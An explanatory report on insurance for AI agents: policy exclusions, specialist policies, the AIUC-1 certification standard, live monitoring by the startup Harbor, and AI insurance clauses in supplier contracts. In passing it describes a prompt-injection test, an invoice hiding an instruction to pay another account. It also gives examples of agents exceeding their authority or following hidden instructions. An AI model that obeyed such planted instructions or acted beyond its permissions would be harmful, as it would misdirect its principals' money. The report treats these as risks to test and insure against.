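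Predictions about how insurers will use AI exclusions vary with what the people making them sell. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, expected 95% of insurers to use the standard exclusions immediately. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Claims Journal in the same article that she expects rapid adoption in most types of policy, but that competition might hold some insurers back. A company that uses AI in every department has good reason to switch insurers if its own excludes AI and others don't.

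About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay for losses above the limits of a company's basic cover. A supplier's certificate might therefore show $10 million of cover when only the $2 million from its general liability policy covers losses caused by AI.

### How much cover is left

The Geneva Association published a grid in October 2025, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance. CSIS counted the results:

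| Verdict | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 13 | 12% |
| Limited | 9 | 8% |
| Excluded | 90 | 80% |

The number of "excluded" cells in the grid overstates the gap in cover, although CSIS presents the grid as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI. An "excluded" cell often means only that the company needs a different policy. A cyber policy, for example, does not cover employment discrimination by a human manager either. If each of the 14 risks were covered by exactly one policy, 98 of the 112 cells would still be marked "excluded", yet a company with all eight policies would have no gap. The risks that no policy covers are a more useful measure. CSIS says there are some, and that cover remains available for injury and property damage, privacy breaches and biased hiring. The grid predates the exclusions of January 2026, which affect cover for injury and property damage.

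Another estimate suggests that insurers have far more exposure to AI than they realize. According to AIUC, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent (Rosanes, July 2026), concentrated in cyber, general liability, directors and officers, and technology errors and omissions policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.), the source of the figure, describes the exposure as "largely unpriced".

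News coverage of the 90% figure does not explain how AIUC calculated it. The calculation would require the total amount that agents could cost insurers and the share of that amount in policies that mention AI. Reliable data on either would be hard to find, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. It is plausible as a rough proportion, because few companies have bought AI insurance and the standard exclusions are less than a year old. But silent exposure does not guarantee cover, because an insurer may contest a large claim and win.

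AIUC sells AI insurance, so it gains if companies and insurers distrust their existing policies. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani co-wrote the report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and experts from brokers and universities. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Dattani answered that legal liabilities had held back wider use of AI at larger companies, which may be true but does not support the 90% figure.

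### How the AI exclusions differ from the cyber exclusions

*ISO Makes AI Excludable*, by insuranceintel, says that insurers fixed "silent cyber" after losses but are fixing "silent AI" before them. This is roughly right about property insurance, where Lloyd's required clear wording only after NotPetya. It is less accurate about general liability, because the Insurance Services Office (ISO) excluded electronic data in 2001, when cyber claims were still rare. And in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI.

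AI exclusions could also remove a wider range of cover than cyber exclusions did. A stolen database is a fairly distinct loss, and a company that lost cover for it could buy a cyber policy instead. AI can be involved in almost anything a company does. Leung and colleagues note that it may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or just part of the background. A broad exclusion could therefore remove cover for ordinary accidents, like the fall at the building site, that nobody would think to insure separately.

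Replacement cover is also less developed than it was for data breaches in 2014, when separate cyber policies had existed for 17 years. Some AI insurance predates the exclusions, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August 2026 that no admitted product replaced what the general liability exclusions removed. A small contractor would have to look for a non-admitted policy or go without cover.

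The AI exclusions may not lead every company to buy a separate AI policy, although cyber exclusions largely led companies to buy separate cyber policies. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines. Insuraviews expects some insurers to keep a blanket exclusion and others to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and can audit. If CFC's approach spreads, the hospital group could require the scheduling company's errors and omissions policy to explicitly cover AI, and the scheduling company would not need to buy another policy.

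## What does insurance for AI agents cover, and what proof does it demand?

A company that wants explicit cover for its AI agents can buy a separate AI policy or find an insurer that will add AI cover to an existing policy. Munich Re, Testudo, Cowbell and the startup Armilla offer separate policies, which differ mainly in what triggers a payout.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Main buyers | On sale |
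|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performs below an agreed measure | Companies that sell or use AI models | Since 2018 |
| Armilla | One of a list of AI failures | Companies that use AI | Since 2025 |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over generative AI | Companies that use generative AI | Since 2026 |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority | Small and medium-sized US businesses | From January 2027 |

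Suppose a vendor guarantees that its software will predict missed appointments with 90% accuracy, and the software manages only 82%. A performance policy like aiSure could pay the refunds the vendor owes its customers. Nobody has to sue, and the two sides can settle the claim by measuring the accuracy. This works well for a model that makes thousands of similar predictions, but less well for agents. An agent that handles 9,999 of 10,000 invoices correctly is 99.99% accurate but can still lose $80,000 on the other one.

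Armilla's first policy in the Lloyd's market had a similar weakness. It covered legal fees and compensation if a chatbot's errors led to a lawsuit. But The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that, in a case like Air Canada's, the policy would have paid only if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. A chatbot that had always given bad refund advice at the same low rate would probably not have met that condition.

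Armilla AI has since raised its limit to $25 million, and it now lists the failures it covers. For agents, the policy covers claims over incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and escalation errors, such as failing to pass a problem to a person. It also covers unintended disclosures of private data without a break-in, which cyber insurers might dispute. Most of the list concerns claims by other people, so the policy would help the scheduling company if an agent it had sold misdirected the hospital group's money, but probably not if an agent it used itself misdirected the company's own $80,000.

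Testudo, which also has Lloyd's backing, insures companies against lawsuits over generative AI. In early 2026, when Testudo was about to start underwriting, S&P Global cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors as an example of how large AI claims can be. Armilla's full $25 million would cover less than 2% of such a settlement. A company that only uses AI models, though, is much less likely to face a claim of that size than a developer like Anthropic.

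### What Cowbell's policy would pay for

Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering the $80,000 payment, because it combines liability cover with cover for a company's own losses. Insurance Journal lists several kinds of cost it may pay:

- investigating an incident and isolating the AI tool
- correcting or withdrawing wrong output, and telling the people who received it
- money the company fails to recover
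- usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, or from a thief using stolen credentials

Bacudo describes an example from Cowbell in which an AI agent that prepares price quotes gets stuck in a loop. It keeps launching other agents and sending customers wrong quotes, and the charges mount until the business suspends the agent. A company could easily overlook this risk, because nobody has stolen anything and no customer has complained yet.

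The cover for lost money seems narrower than the definition of an AI Incident, which includes inaccurate outputs. The cover applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. If the scheduling company let its agent pay any invoice without approval, and the agent misread one, Cowbell could accept that an AI Incident had occurred and still refuse to replace the $80,000.

The company would have a better claim if it had required a person to approve payments above $5,000 and the agent had made one without approval. A written limit on an agent's authority therefore reduces the chance of a loss and makes it easier to prove that a loss is covered.

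Insurance for AI agents can overlap with older kinds of insurance. In another example, a bookkeeping firm's AI agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients demand that the firm pay their penalties and interest. The firm's errors and omissions policy would often cover this claim too, unless it excludes AI. A firm with both policies would need to know which one pays first.

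Cowbell's announcement did not specify a limit or any exclusions, and both could matter more than the list of covered costs. For example, a $50,000 sub-limit on lost funds would leave the scheduling company $30,000 short even if Cowbell accepted its claim in full, and the retention would reduce the payout further.

### AI cover inside other policies

Some insurers add AI cover to existing products instead. CFC began adding explicit AI cover to its policies in June 2026 and extended it to intellectual property insurance in September, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026). AXA XL introduced a cyber endorsement in 2024 for companies that build their own generative AI models. It covers risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

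Cowbell included AI cover in a cyber policy, Prime One, before it announced a separate AI policy. Cowbell (2026) launched Prime One in April, with limits of up to $10 million, for organizations with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, so a company of thirty people would be too small to buy it.

A combined policy avoids disputes between two insurers, but its AI cover may share an aggregate limit with the rest of the policy. If a company with a $10 million limit claims $8 million for a ransomware attack in March, it might have only $2 million left when an agent deletes a customer's records in October.

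### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC, which sells insurance based on audits of AI agents, publishes the most detailed public list of what an insurer might want to know about an agent. This list, the AIUC-1 standard, has six domains. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the 49 requirements of the January 2026 version.

| Domain | Requirements | Requirements for outside testing | Example |
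|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | 0 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 9 | 1 | Restrict the agent to actions that fit its task |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Flag high-risk outputs for a person to review |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Block tool calls beyond the agent's intended scope |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Keep logs of the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent use of the system for cyberattacks |

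According to Aguardic, a company that sells compliance software, all seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, but only some of the security requirements are. A vendor can therefore hold a certificate without meeting every requirement in the table.

The six requirements for outside testing cover attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, outputs outside its scope, risks the customer has defined, hallucinations and tool calls. All but the first specify testing at least every three months. The tool-call test matters most for an agent that handles money. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists this test as mandatory and requires the tester's report to include the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems.

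A tester might send the scheduling company's payment agent an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction or alerts someone. The tester might also try to make the agent open payroll files it does not need. Neither test would measure how often the agent misreads an ordinary invoice, so the tester would have to check that separately, perhaps as part of the test for hallucinations.

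A vendor can meet many of the accountability requirements largely with documents. It needs an acceptable use policy, a record of where it processes data, and written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations that cost customers money. The plans must specify who is responsible and how the company will fix the problem. None of the three plans directly covers an agent that loses its owner's money.

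The requirements on misuse may also be weaker than they first appear. According to LatticeFlow AI, a vendor's guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse must be "implemented and documented", but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the wording as "implement or document". If CompliancePoint's wording is right, a vendor could meet the requirement by describing its model supplier's guardrails, without adding any of its own.

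The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared its 247 AI controls with the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1 and found that the standard fully covered 70, partly covered 73 and did not cover 104. ISO 42001, an international standard for certifying how an organization manages AI, left only 5 uncovered. But ISO 42001 does not require anyone to test a particular agent by attacking it, so its wider coverage does not make it better evidence of how an agent behaves.

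AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. A later update added controls for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to other software, and clarified the requirements for agents' identities and permissions. These additions are relevant to coding agents, which may have access to a company's live databases. Frequent revision keeps the tests up to date, but it means two vendors with valid certificates may have met different versions of the standard.

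### Who does the audit and who runs the tests

Certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company whose customer-service agent is certified. The vendor first agrees which agent the certificate will cover. It then collects evidence, the agent undergoes technical tests, and an auditor writes the final report. The certificate lasts twelve months, provided the agent is tested again at least every three months.

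Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. This review provides stronger evidence than a signed questionnaire, because the auditor can see whether a payment limit exists in the software or only in a policy document.

Accounts differ on who runs the technical tests. Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for them. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says AIUC runs the tests while the auditor collects evidence and writes reports. BSI, another auditor, says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which fits Zeltser's version better. If Zeltser is right, the "third party" in AIUC-1's testing requirements is often AIUC itself.

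### How ElevenLabs got its policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it was the first company with a live insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. Insurers used the results to assess the risk, and ElevenLabs then received the AIUC-1 certificate and the policy.

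ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it did not publish how many tests the agents failed. Each category had about 417 tests on average. Even if an agent passed all 417, and they were a random sample of the situations it would face, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That could mean up to 700 failures in 100,000 such situations.

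This calculation is only a rough guide because real test scenarios are not a random sample. Most callers are not trying to trick a voice agent, so it would probably fail less often in real use than in the tests. But a determined attacker can keep trying until something works, and can use tricks the testers did not think of.

The announcement gives one example of an insured event, an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. It does not state the limit, exclusions or price. AIUC's chief executive calls the insurers only "leading insurers", but Mindgard names Beazley as one insurer that provides AIUC with capital.

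It is also unclear how far the policy protects the businesses that use ElevenLabs. The company says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and customers can complete the rest themselves. One customer with a voice agent for property inquiries did so in four weeks. This suggests that the platform's certificate does not automatically cover each customer's agent. If the scheduling company used ElevenLabs to answer patients' calls, the hospital group should ask which company the policy insures and whether it covers that agent.

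### How the evidence compares with cyber insurance

Most of the evidence an insurer could ask for about an agent has a counterpart in a cyber insurance application.

| Evidence about an agent | Cyber counterpart | What is harder with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log of its actions | Alert and login records | The log may show what the agent did but not why |
| Limits on its tools, data and payments | Limits on administrators' accounts | The agent needs some access to be useful |
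| Human approval of risky actions | Second person to confirm new bank details | People may approve requests without reading them |
| Adversarial tests | Outside scans and simulated attacks | The same test can give a different result the next day |
| A way to stop it and revoke its access | Software that isolates an infected computer | Stopping the agent does not reverse a payment |
| Plan for harmful actions | Incident response plan | The company may have to correct thousands of outputs |

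AIUC-1 covers most of this list, but none of its 49 requirements specifically addresses a shutdown switch or human approval before an agent makes a payment. The closest ones require a company to restrict unsafe tool calls, flag high-risk outputs for review and let people intervene. An underwriter insuring a payment agent should therefore ask about approval separately, even if the agent is certified.

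The answer should include numbers. Suppose the scheduling company's agent handles 200 invoices a day and an employee has to approve each one. At 30 seconds per invoice, that takes an hour and forty minutes, and the employee may soon be clicking "approve" out of habit. If only the five invoices above $5,000 need approval, the employee can compare each one with the original order. A log with some rejected payments would be better evidence that the check works than a log of 200 approvals a day.

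At least one seller, the startup Klaimee, asks for less proof than AIUC. It scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about how the company governs it, runs more than 100 test attacks on it, and promises a result within 24 hours. The process is similar to the scan and questionnaire in a modern cyber insurance application, and it's quick enough for a small company. But the tests cover at least five kinds of failure. If each kind gets 20 tests, an agent that passes them all could still have a failure rate of about 14% for any one kind, by the same calculation as before. Tests on this scale can identify an obviously unsafe agent, but they can't distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

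### Why a certificate can go out of date

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. If the scheduling company's agent passes in January, the company might move it to a newer model in February, rewrite its instructions in March, and then let it issue refunds. The certificate would still be valid, although nobody outside the company had tested the agent now in use.

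Any of these changes could increase the risk of a loss. A new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. Friendlier instructions may make the agent more willing to accept a supplier's excuse for changing its bank details. The refund tool creates a way to lose money that did not exist in January. Cyber controls also weaken, for example when a company adds a server without multi-factor authentication, but updating the accounting software does not usually change how the login works.

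AIUC-1 deals with part of this problem. A company must test its AI system internally before it makes any change that needs formal approval, and must record who approved it. The outside tests follow within three months. But the company has some freedom to decide which changes need approval. And if its AI provider updates a model without notice, the company may have no internal change to approve.

AIUC seems to accept the general point. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that reviews of high-risk AI reach a "deployment-specific" conclusion and that institutions update those reviews. Zeltser advises customers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

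The consequences of a failed quarterly test are also uncertain. Mindgard found no published procedure for fixing the problem and no published grace period. A supplier whose contract requires the certificate should find out before signing whether one failed test would put it in breach.

An out-of-date description could also affect the company's coverage. An insurer might try to rescind a policy, as Travelers did with ICS, if the application described controls the company did not have. A later change to the agent would not make the original answers false, but some policies require the company to maintain the controls it described or report important changes. A company that updates its agents every week should negotiate this wording carefully.

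### Harbor's live monitoring

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has a different answer to the problem of changing agents. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Daniel Elechiguerra founded Harbor with three Stanford classmates (Sellers, 2026, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*). Hinton reported in October 2026 that Harbor had raised $10 million.

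In principle, if the scheduling company changes its model, Harbor can observe the new behavior the same day, without waiting for the next test. Harbor also has a strong reason to make its monitoring work, because it would share the cost of a harmful action it failed to block.

But the monitoring has to be very accurate to be practical. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. If the monitor catches that action but also wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it stops about 100 harmless actions for each harmful one. A company annoyed by this might ask Harbor to block less, which would let more harmful actions through.

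Two $5 million claims would use up everything Harbor raised in October, even if it had spent nothing on staff or software, so a customer should ask whether a larger insurer also backs the promise to pay. Harbor's customers could also suffer losses together, because one mistake in its software might let the same harmful action through at all of them.

### The certifier's conflict of interest

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about several earlier certifications, raises three objections to AIUC-1. The first is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which of their products to submit. A vendor could certify a chatbot that only answers questions, then display the certificate next to an agent that makes payments.

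The second is that vendors choose their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a vendor may prefer one that promises a fast and easy audit. Zeltser says such promises have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used audit report on suppliers' security. Cyber insurers had a similar problem when buyers chose whichever insurer had the shortest form.

Zeltser considers the third objection the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps vendors find and fix gaps before they are certified, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A certifier that fails too many vendors may lose customers. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies, which gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis to debt from the companies that paid them.

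AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. This differs from the rating agencies, which did not insure the debt they rated. But Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. It underwrites for a partner that pays the claims, and it earns a commission, which may be higher when losses are low.

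Suppose a vendor pays a $100,000 premium for a $5 million policy, and AIUC keeps $20,000 as commission. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, the partner, not AIUC, pays the claim, though AIUC might lose a bonus. AIUC's greater risk is that after several such losses the partner would refuse to provide more capital, leaving AIUC with no insurance to sell. That is a serious threat to a young company, but it may take years of claims to show that the tests were too easy.

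The founders' reply also applies only to insured agents. Vendors can buy the certificate without the policy. If one of their agents later causes a large loss, AIUC has gained the certification business, but no AIUC policy covers the loss. Its reputation would suffer, but concern for their reputations did not prevent the rating agencies' mistakes. A stricter arrangement would let the insurer that pays the claims choose the tester, or at least see the full results.

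None of this shows that AIUC has passed an unsafe agent. Mindgard, which sells tests of AI systems and could gain from doubts about other testers, still calls the standard substantive. Customers can rely less on the certificate by reading the report and the latest test results, though few will have the time or expertise to do this for every supplier.

### Policies sold and claims paid

No seller appears to have published how many AI policies it has sold or how much it has paid in claims. ElevenLabs is a named buyer, and AIUC must have others if its business is growing, but one announcement does not show how large the market is. Cowbell cannot have paid claims on its AI policy, which does not go on sale until January. Gallagher's survey finding on AI-linked losses is little help in estimating claims, since those losses may have been covered by ordinary policies or uninsured.

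There are no publicly known claims, so it is unclear whether a misread invoice counts as a "control failure" under these policies, or how a company would prove what an agent was authorized to do on the day of a loss. Sony and its insurers argued for nearly four years over whether an older policy covered a data breach. A buyer of AI insurance today may be the first to have such a dispute over an agent, so it should keep dated records of the agent's permissions, instructions and model version from the day the policy starts.

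## Are customers already requiring AI insurance from suppliers?

Some large companies already require AI insurance from their suppliers, but there seems to be no independent count of how many do. The most detailed account comes from Armilla, which sells the insurance. In the company's newsletter, *Covering AI*, Dawson (2026) reports that members of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, are adding AI to insurance clauses that already require cyber and errors and omissions cover.

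The newsletter quotes a Fortune 100 company's clause requiring the supplier to insure AI-related risks "in amounts satisfactory to" the customer. These risks include claims over bias, hallucinations and copyright infringement, as well as regulatory penalties. Other clauses name AI system failures. The required limits are often more than 10 million per claim, though Dawson does not specify the currency. If the figure is in dollars, it matches the cyber insurance limits that Morgan Lewis found customers asking for from large or high-risk suppliers.

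The quoted clause doesn't specify an amount of cover, so a supplier could buy a $5 million policy and then learn that the customer wanted $10 million. Its list of risks also doesn't name the one most specific to agents, a harmful action such as paying the wrong firm. The list is open-ended and may include such actions, but a supplier could insure against every risk it names and still have no cover for a misdirected payment.

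Three other duties commonly appear in the contracts Armilla has reviewed:

- The supplier must keep documented AI policies, test its compliance at least once a year, and promise that its practices align with ISO 23894 (a standard for managing AI risk), a US government framework and the EU AI Act.
- It may not deploy or update an AI system without the customer's written approval, and the customer has thirty days to review any new technology or outside AI provider.
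- The customer can inspect systems, training data, model architecture, decision logs and tests until two years after the contract ends.

A supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to keep the last two promises. The owner can update the model without asking the supplier's customers and is unlikely to show them the training data.

Dawson gives three examples of suppliers that faced these demands. A platform for AI media and video, with revenue of about $200 million, needed cover for copyright infringement and bias. A group of companies selling hiring software, with revenues from $300 million to more than $3.5 billion, needed cover for discrimination. A mixed group of AI companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and revenue of $100 million to $500 million, needed cover for hallucinations, bias and infringement.

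These suppliers are all far larger than the scheduling company, but Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026), published about three weeks later, describes younger ones. A startup that makes voice agents needed AI insurance before a call-center customer would approve its contract. A company selling image and video models needed copyright cover to close its first seven-figure deal, and a pharmaceutical company asked another AI supplier for proof of insurance. In all three cases, the customer had already approved the product.

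Armilla's account is good evidence that such clauses exist and can delay a sale. It doesn't show how common they are, because suppliers whose customers never ask for AI insurance have little reason to send Armilla their contracts. Ten large customers, or 1% of the Fortune 1000, could have produced every example in the two articles. The May article says that AI insurance is becoming a condition of doing business "in some cases", while the June one calls it a standard condition, a change that its three additional examples do not justify.

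### What brokers, lawyers and governments report

The best independent evidence comes from Alliant's *Insurance Requirements in Contracts* (2026), a manual that helps US public agencies write insurance clauses. Hundreds of public bodies rely on it, according to CSURMA's *Insurance Requirements in Technology Contracts* (2026), a presentation from the California State University's risk pool. The July 2026 edition discusses generative AI and the new exclusions, but its sample technology contract doesn't require AI insurance. It requires $2 million of cyber insurance and, for technology suppliers, $2 million of errors and omissions insurance.

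Alliant, an insurance broker, expects public agencies to decide case by case whether to require AI cover "until a settled pattern emerges". It sees no AI exposure in a simple construction contract, but thinks a customer service or media contractor will probably need intellectual property and professional liability cover. Alliant could earn more if agencies required more policies, so its caution is fairly strong evidence that AI insurance is not yet a normal requirement in public contracts.

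Law firms report that customers often demand indemnities for AI, but it is less clear from their accounts that customers demand insurance. According to Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, procurement teams now commonly ask AI suppliers to pay for claims arising from what their products generate. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* advises customers to require AI insurance too, but says that many vendors have not bought it. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026) summarizes two July discussions with in-house lawyers about liability, changing terms and weak oversight after signing, but does not mention insurance.

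No known public tender seems to mention AI insurance. Public contracts with cyber insurance clauses are easy to find, so this absence is some evidence that public buyers rarely require AI insurance. There also appears to be no independent survey of whether companies require it from their suppliers.

Some customers may require AI cover through contracts that don't mention AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the new generative AI exclusion on general liability policies can affect whether a builder complies with its contracts or qualifies to bid. If a contract requires general liability cover without unusual exclusions, a builder whose insurer adds the AI exclusion could be in breach.

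### Insurance, certificates and questionnaires

Customers make at least three kinds of requests of suppliers about AI, and only one of them calls for an insurance policy. Counting every question a customer asks about AI would therefore overestimate demand for AI insurance.

| Request | What the supplier provides | What the customer gains if an agent causes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or disclosure | Answers about its AI and controls | Possibly a claim over a false answer |
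| Certification | An outside auditor's certificate or report | No payment from the certificate itself |
| AI insurance | A policy that covers named AI risks | An insurer's money, if the supplier is liable and the policy applies |

Government documents offer clearer examples of requests for information. California DGS's *SCM V1 Chapter 5 February 2025 Edition* (2025), part of the state's contracting manual, lists insurance requirements and a notice about disclosing generative AI as separate items. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause for AI systems. Suppliers would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and be able to produce documents consistent with the government's AI risk framework, according to Fox Rothschild (2026), but they could do both without buying insurance.

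In the contracts Dawson describes, customers ask suppliers to promise alignment with ISO 23894. This is weaker than asking for a certificate such as AIUC-1, because no outsider has to check the promise. A customer could also demand a certificate without asking about insurance. Armilla predicts that AI insurance will become a routine requirement, as SOC 2 did. But SOC 2 is an audit report, so its spread shows only that customers can start routinely asking for proof.

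Armilla also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that 90% of AI vendors will use "insurance-backed performance guarantees" by 2028. Such guarantees are closer to Munich Re's performance cover than to liability insurance for harm to others. IDC made the forecast in October 2024, before most of today's AI policies were on sale, so it is not evidence of current contract terms.

### What the survey of 600 buyers measured

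Sellers of AI insurance most often cite a figure from the Geneva Association. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 100 business insurance customers in each of six countries: China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

The February 2025 survey included only people who influenced insurance decisions at organizations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years. They were a sensible group to ask about a new policy, but the survey excluded companies that don't use AI or rarely buy insurance. The wording of one question, about which AI risks respondents wanted their insurance to cover, also presupposed that they wanted cover.

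Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it cautiously. Over 70% of organizations with more than 50 employees said they would pay at least 10% more, compared with less than 40% of those with up to 20. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large organizations believed their existing insurance already covered generative AI. Some of them may therefore decide against a new policy, even if they are wrong about their coverage.

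Respondents most often wanted AI risks included in cyber insurance, though over 40% also favored standalone cover. A company could add AI cover to its cyber policy through an endorsement at its next renewal, without buying from a specialist insurer.

The survey covered companies' insurance for themselves, not whether they would reject a supplier that lacked AI insurance, so the 90% figure doesn't directly measure what they require in contracts. Respondents could also say yes without committing to buy anything. A company that pays $100,000 a year for insurance can say it would pay another $10,000 without seeing a policy, its exclusions or a bill. Most small and medium-sized companies still don't have even cyber insurance, which has been on sale for nearly thirty years.

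A contract requirement can create demand for insurance even where few suppliers are interested in it. The scheduling company might buy a $20,000 policy that it would never have chosen for its own protection if it could otherwise lose a $400,000 contract. Strong interest in insurance among buyers doesn't prove that contracts require it.

### The supplier in the middle

Bargaining power in AI contracts depends on who needs the deal more. The in-house lawyers said it often came from the size of the deal, the value of the relationship and timing. Fenwick and Loeb & Loeb can therefore both be right, although Fenwick describes customers pushing risk onto their suppliers, while Loeb & Loeb reports that suppliers are resisting terms that customers once obtained fairly easily, such as unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality.

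A startup trying to win its first Fortune 100 customer has little bargaining power, but a large technology company has much more, even against a big public university system. CSURMA calls major technology vendors "notoriously stingy" with indemnities and says they won't make the full limits of their cyber or errors and omissions policies available to a customer. It advises universities to get as much as they can, ideally more than the value of the contract.

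Many AI suppliers are the weaker party both in their contracts with customers and in their contracts with model providers. The scheduling company would be in this position with the hospital group and with the provider of its AI model. OpenAI's standard business terms, as quoted by CSIS, limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the liability. Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms, so changing providers would not help much. According to CSIS, even large companies say they accept terms from model providers that they would refuse from any other kind of vendor.

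The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that the vendors' AI infringes someone's rights. These promises do not cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, regulatory penalties or harm from an agent's autonomous actions.

In the following example, the scheduling company sells the hospital group an AI agent for $400,000 a year and pays a model provider $60,000 a year. Its contract with the hospital group caps its liability at $5 million, and the company is responsible for a $3 million loss.

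| Cause of the $3 million loss | Most the model provider would owe | Left with the scheduling company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong firms | $60,000 | At least $2.94 million |
| The agent rejects older job applicants | $60,000 | At least $2.94 million |
| The agent's output infringes a copyright | $3 million, if the indemnity fully applies | Possibly nothing |

The $2.94 million is more than seven years of revenue from the hospital contract. The company might not recover even the $60,000, because it would have to show that the model provider was legally responsible. Honigman says AI vendors routinely refuse to promise that their products will perform to any standard, which makes legal responsibility hard to show when a model simply gives a bad answer.

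The copyright row may also be too optimistic. CSIS treats the large model providers' indemnities as an exception to the twelve-month cap, but Honigman says most AI vendor agreements apply the cap to indemnities as well. The scheduling company needs to check whether its own contract caps the indemnity. If it does, a copyright claim would leave the company with the same $2.94 million as the other two losses.

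EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, suggests that customers ask for the right to see an AI vendor's agreements with the subcontractors that process their data, so they can check security standards. If the hospital group saw the scheduling company's agreement with its model provider, it might also learn that the company can recover almost nothing from the provider, which would make the company's own insurance more important to the group.

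### When no policy matches the clause

A supplier that receives an AI insurance clause should first check what its current insurance covers. Armilla recommends asking the broker in writing whether the policy expressly covers AI claims, whether its exclusion for contractual promises leaves the supplier's indemnities uninsured, and who decides whether AI caused a loss. The exclusion for contractual promises could also leave the supplier to pay any refunds it owes under a performance guarantee.

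The supplier can then ask its insurer to change the policy. The law firm Haynes Boone says policies are often negotiable when a company buys or renews them, so the supplier should raise the matter before a customer is waiting for an answer. Fenwick lists several ways to fill gaps in AI cover, including custom-written endorsements, extra policies that cover what the main ones do not, and captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure. A company of thirty people would probably find only the endorsement practical.

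If the insurer refuses, the supplier can look for a separate AI policy. Armilla says it can issue one within 24 hours that covers nearly the same risks as the Fortune 100 clause. That would solve the timing problem but leave little time to examine an AI system. The supplier still has to compare the policy with the clause item by item, including any sub-limits.

When no affordable policy matches the customer's requirement, the supplier has to negotiate the contract. It can ask the customer to replace "satisfactory" with a dollar figure, drop risks the product does not create, or limit the supplier's liability to the amount of its insurance, an option Morgan Lewis raises for cyber insurance. Fenwick suggests tying the indemnity to fees and excluding harm caused by the customer's misuse, altered prompts or data. It warns that a broad, unlimited indemnity can make a startup harder to insure,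 worry future investors and lead other customers to expect the same terms.

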